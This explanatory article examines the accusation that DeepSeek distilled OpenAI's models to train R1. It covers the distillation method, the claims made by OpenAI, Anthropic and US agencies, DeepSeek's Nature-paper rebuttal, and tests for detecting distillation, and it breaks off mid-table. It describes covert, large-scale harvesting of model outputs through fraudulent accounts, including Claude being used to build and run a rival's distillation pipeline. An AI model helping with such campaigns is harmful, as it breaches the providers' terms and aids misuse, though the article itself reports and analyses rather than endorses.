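# OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek distilled its models, and the secrecy of training data

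## What OpenAI and Microsoft alleged, and what account records can show

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that began inside the hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek reported that R1 matched or beat leading American models on several standard tests and cost a fraction as much to build. A week later, US technology shares lost almost $1 trillion in market value in a day.

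By 29 January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, were investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had taken data from OpenAI's models without authorisation, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from its models. DeepSeek responded in September 2025, in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published. Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek publishes its training data, so outsiders cannot look up what went into R1. OpenAI's case rests mainly on account records, which show who sent prompts to its models, how many they sent, and what the models returned.

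### How one model learns from another

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a passage but follows instructions badly. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples of prompts and good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's slightly older o1 are reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace (the step-by-step working) before the answer. R1 is open-weight, meaning DeepSeek put the trained parameters online for download, though not the training data. OpenAI kept o1's parameters to itself, so outside software could reach o1 only through OpenAI's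 API, the paid interface for sending prompts.

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a developer wants a student that handles word problems better. The developer asks the teacher what twelve pens cost if three cost $2. The teacher writes that twelve pens make four groups of three, that each group costs $2, and that the total is $8. The developer stores the question and answer as one training example, does the same with a hundred thousand other questions, and fine-tunes the student on the lot. For each example the training adjusts the student's parameters θ to lower the quantity

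$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where x is the question, the y's are the tokens of the teacher's answer in order, and p is the probability that the student gives to each token after reading everything before it. If the student puts only 1% on "four" after "twelve pens make", that token adds about 4.6 to the sum. At 90% it adds about 0.1. Lowering the sum over many examples pushes the student to set out problems the way the teacher does, including problems that nobody ever put to the teacher.

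Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who named the method in 2015, trained the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to all possible answers. That requires access to those probabilities. An API customer mostly gets text, which is enough for the procedure above.

A teacher model can also grade the student's answers. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning favours the high scorers. The scores shape the student even if none of the teacher's text enters its training data. The grading requests would still appear in the account records of the company that runs the teacher, even if they left little trace in the student's wording.

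None of this is suspect in itself. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, and even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of misconduct, calls the method widely used and legitimate. (Anthropic is the US company that makes the Claude models.)

### What the accusation can mean

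The claim that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models can refer to quite different conduct. OpenAI means that people at DeepSeek queried its models to collect the outputs as training data for a rival model. Such deliberate distillation breaks OpenAI's terms.

Developers sometimes permit distillation of their models. In October 2024 OpenAI added tools to its API for fine-tuning its smaller models on the outputs of its larger ones. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly lets others distil it, and DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller versions built on other companies' open models.

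A model can also be exposed to ChatGPT's answers incidentally. People have posted these answers all over the web since late 2022, so a developer who gathers web pages for pre-training collects some of them without ever sending OpenAI a prompt. Every large model trained since then has probably had some in its training data. Incidental exposure leaves no entry in OpenAI's account records, which matter because they bear only on deliberate exposure.

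OpenAI's terms of use, as they stood in January 2025, barred users from using "Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI." The separate business terms, which cover the API, carry a similar clause with a few exceptions, including one for fine-tuning models inside OpenAI's own service. Most providers have such a rule, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*. The rule restricts what customers do with the output, so a customer could buy the hundred thousand word problems above for a study of arithmetic teaching without breaking it, but would break it by using them to build a competing model.

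Breaking such a rule is a breach of contract, and that differs from copyright infringement in who is bound. A contract binds the parties to it. OpenAI can close a customer's account or sue the customer for damages, but somebody who found the same answers on a public web page has promised OpenAI nothing. Copyright binds everyone, but it needs a protected work and an owner, and OpenAI would struggle to supply either. US law protects only works with a human author, and OpenAI's own terms hand the user whatever rights the company has in the output. Politicians and think tanks who call the conduct theft are therefore using a stronger word than the clearest legal claim supports. (Whether OpenAI is well placed to complain, given how it gathered its own training data, is a separate argument.)

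### The claims of January 2025

Three different sets of people made the January claims, with different degrees of confidence, and later retellings tend to run them together.

The most concrete claim comes from unnamed sources. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in the autumn of 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw individuals extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. The researchers believed that these individuals "may be linked to DeepSeek", and Microsoft told OpenAI. The same sources said that the activity could violate OpenAI's terms, or could mean that the group had got around limits on how much data it could obtain. Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI did not respond to Bloomberg's request about the investigation. The Decoder, drawing on the Bloomberg and *Financial Times* stories, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had blocked the accounts on suspicion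 of unauthorised distillation.

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had found evidence of distillation. It was more careful with Bloomberg, saying that it was "aware of and reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share more as it learned more. In a third statement, to *Fortune*, OpenAI did not mention DeepSeek but said that companies in China and others were constantly trying to distil leading US models. Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* that OpenAI declined to give *Fortune* details of its evidence against DeepSeek.

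David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the most direct accusation. He told Fox News on 28 January that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but he did not describe the evidence. OpenAI responded to his remarks the next day with a noticeably weaker statement to Bloomberg.

Nobody published any evidence that month. OpenAI and Microsoft did not say how many accounts or prompts were involved, give dates more exact than the season, release a sample of the queries, or say which OpenAI models the accounts had used. The timing does fit the accusation. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December, and DeepSeek released V3 in late December and R1, which it built from V3, in January 2025. But OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning traces from users, so anyone collecting its output through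 ordinary use would have got the answers without the full working. Nolan suggests that the answers, which are themselves laid out in steps, might have been enough to help train a rival.

### What OpenAI said to Congress

OpenAI made a more specific accusation in a statement to the US House Select Committee on China, which the committee included in its April 2025 report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. OpenAI said, without giving figures, that DeepSeek employees had extracted reasoning outputs from its models and had also used the models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. The earlier allegation referred only to "individuals they believe may be linked" to DeepSeek. The mention of grading also widened the charge beyond copying answers.

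On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the same committee a letter on "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". News agencies first described it as a memo they had seen, but OpenAI released it publicly, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. According to the Reuters text in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US laboratories and wrote that it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. OpenAI added that DeepSeek employees had written code to query US models and obtain their output. Just Security, a law and policy journal, treats this detail as corroborating what Anthropic reported later that month.

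The letter is largely about DeepSeek's next model. According to a Bloomberg article carried by the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI warned that DeepSeek was using distillation to train the successor to R1, and had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out. The article tells us little about R1 itself beyond the fact that OpenAI had held its view for a year.

In written testimony for a hearing of the committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute stated as fact, without OpenAI's hedging, that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He cited DeepSeek's own description of using external data, which is a different kind of evidence from account records and needs to be weighed separately.

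### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published the first numbers on 23 February 2026, when it reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek generated over 150,000 of those exchanges, less than 1%, and Anthropic did not say how many of the accounts were DeepSeek's. News stories about DeepSeek often quote the combined totals for all three companies.

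Anthropic did explain how it made the attribution. It compared internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the company. The prompts were requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade responses against a rubric so that the grades could be used in reinforcement learning, and reword politically sensitive questions in forms safe from censorship. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for sending that combination of requests in large numbers. The grading requests also resemble what OpenAI had described to the House committee ten months earlier.

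A second disclosure, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), covers seven Chinese laboratories and has much larger counts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
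| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The periods differ, so the columns can't be used to rank the laboratories. Still, DeepSeek's July traffic averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day, several times its entire February count.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had been passing some of its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, and collecting the exchanges for training. An unknown share of the 12.1 million exchanges may therefore have served customers without ever reaching a training set. But Anthropic also found in its own experiments that distillation gives a significant gain with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a lower count would not rule out a significant effect.

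### The US government's charge and China's reply

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed with a joint advisory. In its title, given in full in the NSA's notice, they accused AI firms based in China of "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" against American ones. The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. They named six firms and listed the American models they said each had targeted. They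 accused DeepSeek of running organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The phrase "since late 2024" is relevant to R1 because it covers the months just before the model's release and matches what Bloomberg's sources had said about Microsoft. The agencies also criticized the $5.6 million training cost that had made DeepSeek famous, saying it leaves out the cost of data acquired through malicious distillation. They said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that Beijing directed them.

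China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. Its spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and said distillation was a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones. The spokesperson also promised countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), who reported this for the state-run *Global Times* in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, themselves complained that the agencies had provided no evidence.

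The ministry's point about neutrality does not answer the accusation. The US agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to doing it covertly and without permission. The ministry had also said in July that many US companies distil Chinese models. That would be a double standard only if those companies also lacked permission, and licences like R1's grant it. The ministry's complaint about evidence is stronger, because readers cannot check the list of companies and target models, even though it is specific.

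### Allegations about the newest models

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract protected reasoning from its models, with the earliest activity in the first week of July. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI's report, called the activity "consistent with" adversarial distillation, which it defines as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. OpenAI tied a core cluster of the activity to Moonshot. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for that link. Moonshot is a different company from DeepSeek, and the charge has no direct bearing on R1.

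A month later *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. It cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. The Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) identifies the models as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the sources are right, their account is stronger evidence than a count of exchanges in one respect, because it concerns what went into a named model. But it depends entirely on their word, and the DeepSeek model came out 21 months after R1.

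### From an account to a training set

Account records prove the charge about R1 only if the accounts belonged to people working for DeepSeek and those people were collecting training data, not, say, testing a competitor's product. DeepSeek must also have kept the output and used it to train R1 or its base model, V3.

A provider can do well on the early steps because it holds payment details, addresses, timestamps and the prompts themselves. Anthropic says it has used such records to trace traffic to individual researchers. Prompts also provide some evidence of intent, since a person trying out a chatbot would not send tens of thousands of near-identical requests for step-by-step reasoning.

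The later steps happen on the other company's computers, where the provider normally can't see them. But Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese laboratory, had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic's own records covered some of the training. Anthropic also names the Alibaba models (Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) that it believes benefited from Claude's output. It asserts that DeepSeek trained on Claude's responses but doesn't name a model. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about R1. Nolan said in the first week of the dispute that without DeepSeek's internal data, OpenAI would find it difficult to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done.

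Outsiders cannot check even the early steps. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its February findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only totals and descriptions. There are decent reasons to withhold the logs, since they contain customers' data and publishing them would help the next group avoid detection. OpenAI and Anthropic also stand to gain from the accusations, because they compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. Several companies and three agencies describe similar behaviour, which lends the accusations some support. How much depends on whether the agencies gathered their own evidence or relied on what the companies gave them, which is not public.

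The 2026 allegations make the older charge somewhat more believable, because a company that harvested Claude's output on a large scale in July 2026 is more likely than a random company to have harvested OpenAI's in the autumn of 2024. But this infers earlier conduct from later conduct, and DeepSeek's methods, staff and incentives may all have changed in between. Only a few of the claims cover the months before R1: the observations that Bloomberg's sources attributed to Microsoft, OpenAI's statements about what it found, and the agencies' phrase about late 2024. All of them concern what left OpenAI's servers, while DeepSeek holds the record of what went into R1.

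## DeepSeek's answer in the Nature paper

DeepSeek replied on 17 September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper that the company had first posted in January. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the model. One paragraph of the supplement, also in Appendix A.1 of the long preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), addresses text from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also answered in a statement to the referees and in experiments on whether a model can learn to reason without copying a teacher model.

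### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model that it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. The web pages in that data could have included text generated by other companies' models. DeepSeek says the model's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, when its training text stops. Bloomberg's sources put the suspicious extraction in the autumn of 2024, too late for the pre-training data if it really ends in July. Anything collected that autumn would more plausibly have been used in a later stage of training.

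DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate. The questions covered mathematics, coding, science and logic, and a program could check the answers. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A correct attempt earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. The training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

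$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here r is the reward for an attempt and A is how strongly the training pushes the model towards it, or away from it if A is negative. Suppose two of the 16 attempts are right and format doesn't affect the reward. Then A is about +2.65 for each right attempt and about −0.38 for each wrong one. Nobody supplies the working, so training reinforces whatever working led to right answers. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew much longer, and after about step 8,000 it began to write "wait" often as it went back over its work.

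On this account, another company's model could have supplied some of the questions or reference answers, but not the reasoning traces. It would not have graded the answers either, because DeepSeek graded with fixed rules rather than a model at this stage.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand "cold-start" examples of readable reasoning. To make these examples, it took correct traces from R1-Zero and had V3, the fine-tuned version of V3-Base, tidy them up. Human annotators also rewrote some traces in a conversational style, and DeepSeek used these to prompt "an LLM" to rewrite more, which people then checked. DeepSeek does not name that LLM, which was probably V3, but the description would fit a rival's model equally well.

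After a round of reinforcement learning on the cold-started model, DeepSeek assembled 804,745 fine-tuning samples and trained V3-Base on them. About 600,000 were reasoning samples written by the model from the previous round, with V3 judging some of the answers. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek reused parts of V3's fine-tuning data for these. That data had about 1.5 million samples, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a study of R1 on medical licensing questions. The R1 paper leaves out who or what wrote the reused samples. According to DeepSeek's earlier technical report on V3, an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote the non-reasoning answers and human annotators checked them, but that leaves open where V2.5's training data came from.

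The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, which ran for 1,700 steps. In the final 400, DeepSeek added reward models trained to score answers for helpfulness and safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by V3, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with "model-generated responses" labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek doesn't say which model wrote those responses or who labelled them.

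| Stage | Where DeepSeek says the training text came from | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | The model's own attempts | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| After cold start | R1-Zero's traces, rewritten by V3, an unnamed LLM and people | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| After first reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
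| After 800,000 samples | The previous model's traces, plus V3's fine-tuning data | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| Final R1 | The model's own attempts, scored by rules and reward models | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

(Codeforces is a competitive programming site. AlpacaEval measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to ordinary requests over those of a reference model.)

### The wording of the denial

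DeepSeek begins Appendix A.1 with a broad claim about V3-Base's training data: "we exclusively use plain web pages and e-books, without incorporating any synthetic data." If true, this rules out deliberate distillation from any company's models during pre-training, including OpenAI's. The wording is a little loose, since DeepSeek mentions elsewhere that it filtered GitHub files in the same data, and those aren't really plain web pages.

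DeepSeek then concedes that some web pages contain "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3-Base may have acquired knowledge indirectly. Such incidental exposure is consistent with the claim about synthetic data only if "synthetic" means text that a developer generated or obtained on purpose, not model-written text that a crawler happened to collect. DeepSeek does not say how many of these pages it found or whether it removed any. It did remove about six million texts in mathematics alone to keep test questions out of the training data. Model-written answers are harder to detect than known test questions, but DeepSeek had noticed them and could presumably have filtered out some.

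Finally, DeepSeek writes that it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the pre-training cooldown, and that all the data in that phase came from web crawling. It doesn't define cooldown. Developers normally use the word for the last stretch of pre-training, when they shrink each parameter adjustment towards zero and often switch to a smaller, cleaner mix of text with more mathematics and code. Text used then tends to have an outsized effect on the finished model, so a developer who wanted to secretly train a base model on a teacher model's answers would probably do it in this phase. But DeepSeek's denial covers only OpenAI's data, the cooldown and intentional inclusion, and it adds nothing to the opening claim if that claim is true.

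All of this concerns pre-training. The appendix contains no similar denial about V3's fine-tuning data, the cold-start examples, the 800,000 samples or the data used to train the reward models. Elsewhere in the supplement, DeepSeek describes the sources of most of this data and nearly always names its own models, but that is weaker than ruling out a source. The gap matters because output extracted in the autumn of 2024 could most easily have been used in these stages.

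### What DeepSeek told the referees

*Nature* published the review file alongside the paper. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, according to *Nature*'s news story, which Scientific American reprinted as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledged that the base model, like most others, would have been trained on whatever AI-written text was already on the web. The team also responded to the referees' comments by clarifying what kinds of data it had used, adding detail on safety and toning down language that made the model sound human.

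This statement is about R1 itself, so it covers the later stages that Appendix A.1 does not address, but only for reasoning examples. It could be true even if OpenAI's models had written some of the ordinary chat answers in V3's fine-tuning data. It could also be true if they had graded answers and filtered data, as OpenAI alleged to the House committee.

Some of the grading may have an innocent explanation. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek reports that it used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers on two benchmarks and GPT-4o to label answers in its safety tests. This traffic would appear in OpenAI's records as requests to grade answers. Testing a model usually takes far fewer requests than scoring answers to train it, but OpenAI has published no counts that would let outsiders tell the two apart. Testing would not explain the filtering and transforming of training data that OpenAI also described.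 DeepSeek writes that the o1 API was hard to access from mainland China, so it took the full o1 model's scores from official reports.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is fair, but publication is a limited test of this claim. Referees can ask for more detail, but they don't search a company's servers. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said he could not be 100% sure that R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI examples. He put more weight on other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method.

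### The experiments

DeepSeek's best evidence is R1-Zero, which scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 before the cold-start examples existed. DeepSeek made those examples from R1-Zero's traces, and the finished R1 scored only slightly higher, at 79.8%. (The January preprint gave R1-Zero 71.0%, according to a Chinese translation by the blogger ArthurChiao.) So even if OpenAI's output entered the later stages of training, DeepSeek did not need it to reach roughly R1's level in contest mathematics.

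The same argument is much weaker for other abilities. Between R1-Zero and R1, the Codeforces rating rose by almost 600 points and the AlpacaEval score more than tripled. More than half of the Codeforces gain and about half of the AlpacaEval gain came in the last two stages, which used V3's fine-tuning data and the reward models. DeepSeek gives the least detail about its sources for these stages. Anyone can download R1-Zero and check its scores, but outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's account of how it was trained.

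DeepSeek also ran an experiment to rule out the possibility that a base model had already absorbed another model's reasoning traces. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, the month before OpenAI released o1. DeepSeek trained it with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and compared the result with Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek's version scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's and 9.3% for GPT-4o. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's version scored 18.1% and Alibaba's scored 4.6%. The 2025 result is more reliable because Alibaba released the model before that exam took place, so the model cannot have memorised the questions.

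This rules out o1 as the source of the small model's gains, but not GPT-4 and other older OpenAI models, whose step-by-step solutions had been on the web for more than a year. A score of 22.3% is also far below 77.9%. And the result is slightly at odds with DeepSeek's remark that its early trials on 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models "consistently failed to yield meaningful improvements" on AIME. Perhaps Qwen2-Math did better because Alibaba had specialised it in mathematics, in which case the choice of base model matters a great deal.

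Another of DeepSeek's comparisons shows how tempting it would be to copy a good reasoning model. Reinforcement learning alone brought Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to 47.0% on AIME 2024, while fine-tuning the same base model on R1's 800,000 samples brought it to 72.6%. The mathematics samples in that set average about 6,000 tokens, mostly reasoning steps. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a newsletter article from early 2025, points out that o1 hid its reasoning steps, so OpenAI's customers could not collect similar samples from it. Even so, academic researchers were openly distilling o1 by November 2024. Because the steps were hidden, DeepSeek probably did not copy R1's long style of reasoning from o1, but it could still have trained on o1's answers.

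Other laboratories have since had success with this kind of reinforcement learning. Tunstall said their attempts suggest that DeepSeek's recipe is probably good enough without OpenAI's examples, and that "you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning". In March 2025, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported 50% on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B, slightly above DeepSeek's own result with that model, and released its code and data. Some projects that people describe as replications of R1 repeat a different part of the work. Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, for example, is a small model fine-tuned on 350,000 reasoning traces from R1. It confirms that R1's outputs are useful for training other models, which nobody disputes, but it provides no evidence about how R1 itself was trained.

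### Why the base model still matters

The experiments make it plausible that reinforcement learning produced R1's reasoning. They do not show that V3-Base was trained without OpenAI's text. The method works only if the base model can already solve some of the problems, and V3-Base could have gained that ability from such text.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, another of the referees, explained the dependence in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. If every attempt at a question is wrong, he said, "there is no learning signal whatsoever." The formula above gives the same result, since 16 equal rewards make every A zero. If a model gets a question right 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a correct one. V3-Base averaged 15.6% on AIME before the training began, and at that rate about 93% of groups will contain a correct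 attempt. A better base model therefore gets useful feedback on far more questions from the start of training.

In the same paragraph as the denial, DeepSeek writes that the mathematics and code in its pre-training data had exposed V3-Base to many reasoning traces, which let the model produce plausible candidate solutions. Reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. Some of those traces may be among the answers from OpenAI's models that DeepSeek noticed on the web. DeepSeek has not estimated how many there were, or how much they helped.

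Science News states that DeepSeek also trained V3-Base "in the traditional supervised manner". That would be a serious problem for the R1-Zero result, but Science News appears to confuse V3-Base with V3. DeepSeek says it produced V3 by applying supervised fine-tuning to V3-Base, and trained R1-Zero from V3-Base without that step. V3-Base may still have learned some of its mathematics from ChatGPT's answers in its web text. R1-Zero's climb from 15.6% to 77.9% doesn't show whether it did, because reinforcement learning would also improve a model that had learned its mathematics entirely from human writing.

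## Tests for traces of OpenAI's models in DeepSeek's

Because V3 and R1 are open-weight, outsiders can test them directly for OpenAI's influence. People began doing so within days of V3's release in December 2024, mostly by asking the model what it was.

### Asking the model its name

V3 told some users that it was "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture", according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. On 27 December the AI researcher Lucas Beyer reported that V3 claimed to be ChatGPT in five of eight attempts and DeepSeek-V3 in the other three. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) records the same answer from a copy of V3 hosted by Hugging Face. That copy ran outside DeepSeek's service, so DeepSeek can't have produced the answer by passing the question to OpenAI.

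But a model's answer about where it came from is only a prediction of likely text. When an AI assistant gives its name on a web page written since late 2022, that name is very often ChatGPT. The ChatGPT answers that DeepSeek found in V3-Base's training web pages could be enough to make the model call itself ChatGPT. Neowin mentions that Google's Gemini-Pro called itself Wenxin, a Baidu model, when users asked in Chinese.

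*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models claimed to be some other known model when pressed with questions about their developer, location and partners. V3 scored 0.25 and R1 0.29. The base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.288, and the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions scored 0.082. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the same kind of training cut the score from 0.208 to 0.001. This training mostly teaches the model to give the right name and doesn't undo what the base model read, so a low score may simply mean that the developer took care to teach the right name.

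Microsoft's Phi-4 is a clearer example of the problem. Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed for GPT distillation, yet it didn't get the highest score, because its answers usually named Microsoft as its maker, alone or with OpenAI. When they counted only false names that the question hadn't suggested, V3's score fell to 0.07 and R1's to 0.05.

Some models were still confused about their identity in 2026. *STEMMA* (2026) reports that adversarial questioning revealed identity inconsistencies in 82% of conversations with MiniMax-M2.5 and 74% with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, but almost none with GPT-5.4-Nano or Grok-4.1-fast. Anthropic has accused both MiniMax and Alibaba of distilling Claude, so these inconsistencies may be some evidence of distillation. But a model trained on unfiltered web pages would show them too.

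### Comparing writing style

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models. It correctly identified which model had written a new answer 97.1% of the time. When the models were tested in pairs, V3 and GPT-4o were the hardest to tell apart, but the classifier was still right 97.2% of the time. V3's writing is therefore somewhat similar to GPT-4o's, but far from identical.

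A model fine-tuned on another model's answers picks up some of its style. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In another test, they trained the classifier without one model and checked which of the other models it attributed that model's answers to. It labelled 76.0% of DeepSeek's answers as Phi-4's, and 82.8% of Grok's as ChatGPT's. If resemblance to ChatGPT proved distillation, this test would implicate xAI more than DeepSeek.

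In March 2025, Copyleaks, a company that sells AI-text detection, found that 74.2% of R1's texts matched OpenAI's style, according to Techeconomy's *Did DeepSeek-R1 Train on OpenAI's Model?*. The company used three classifiers and counted a match only when all three agreed, but it had trained them on just four model families (Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's), Digital Journal reported. Its false-positive rate of 0.04% measures mistakes about who wrote a text, not the chance that a model with no OpenAI training data happens to write like OpenAI's. Copyleaks also found no match for 99.3% of Phi-4's texts and took this as a sign of independent training, even though Phi-4 was built on GPT distillation.

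One of Lee and colleagues' results looks more damaging to DeepSeek. They had a judge model rate how closely other models' answers to mathematics questions resembled o1-preview's, on a scale from 1 to 5. R1 scored 4.68, level with OpenAI's own o1-mini and above the full o1, which scored 4.50. But good solutions to the same problem tend to be similar. In a comparable test against GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.31 on mathematics, higher than V3's 4.13.

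Similar behavior can be misleading even on the simpler question of whether a developer built one model from another's parameters. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) shows that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its fine-tuned descendant. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) warns of false positives for the same reason. Both papers present statistical tests for that question, but these don't address the accusation against DeepSeek, because it never had OpenAI's parameters.

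### Measuring the change since an earlier model

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, try to get round the problem by measuring change. They ask whether a model finds a suspected teacher's text more predictable than an earlier model from the same family did. Their score is

$$f(T_k(x_i), S) = -\left(\ell_S(x_i, y_i^{(k)}) - \ell_R(x_i, y_i^{(k)})\right)$$

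Here x is a test question, T is one of the candidate teachers, and y is T's answer to x. S is the suspected student, and R is the reference, ideally an earlier model that never saw the teacher's output. The loss ℓ is the quantity that fine-tuning lowers, averaged over the tokens of the answer. A low loss means the model could easily have written the text itself. The bracket gives the change in loss from reference to student, and the minus sign turns a fall in loss into a positive score.

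Suppose there are two candidates:

| Candidate | Loss under the student | Loss under the reference | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher A | 1.10 | 1.60 | 0.50 |
| Teacher B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

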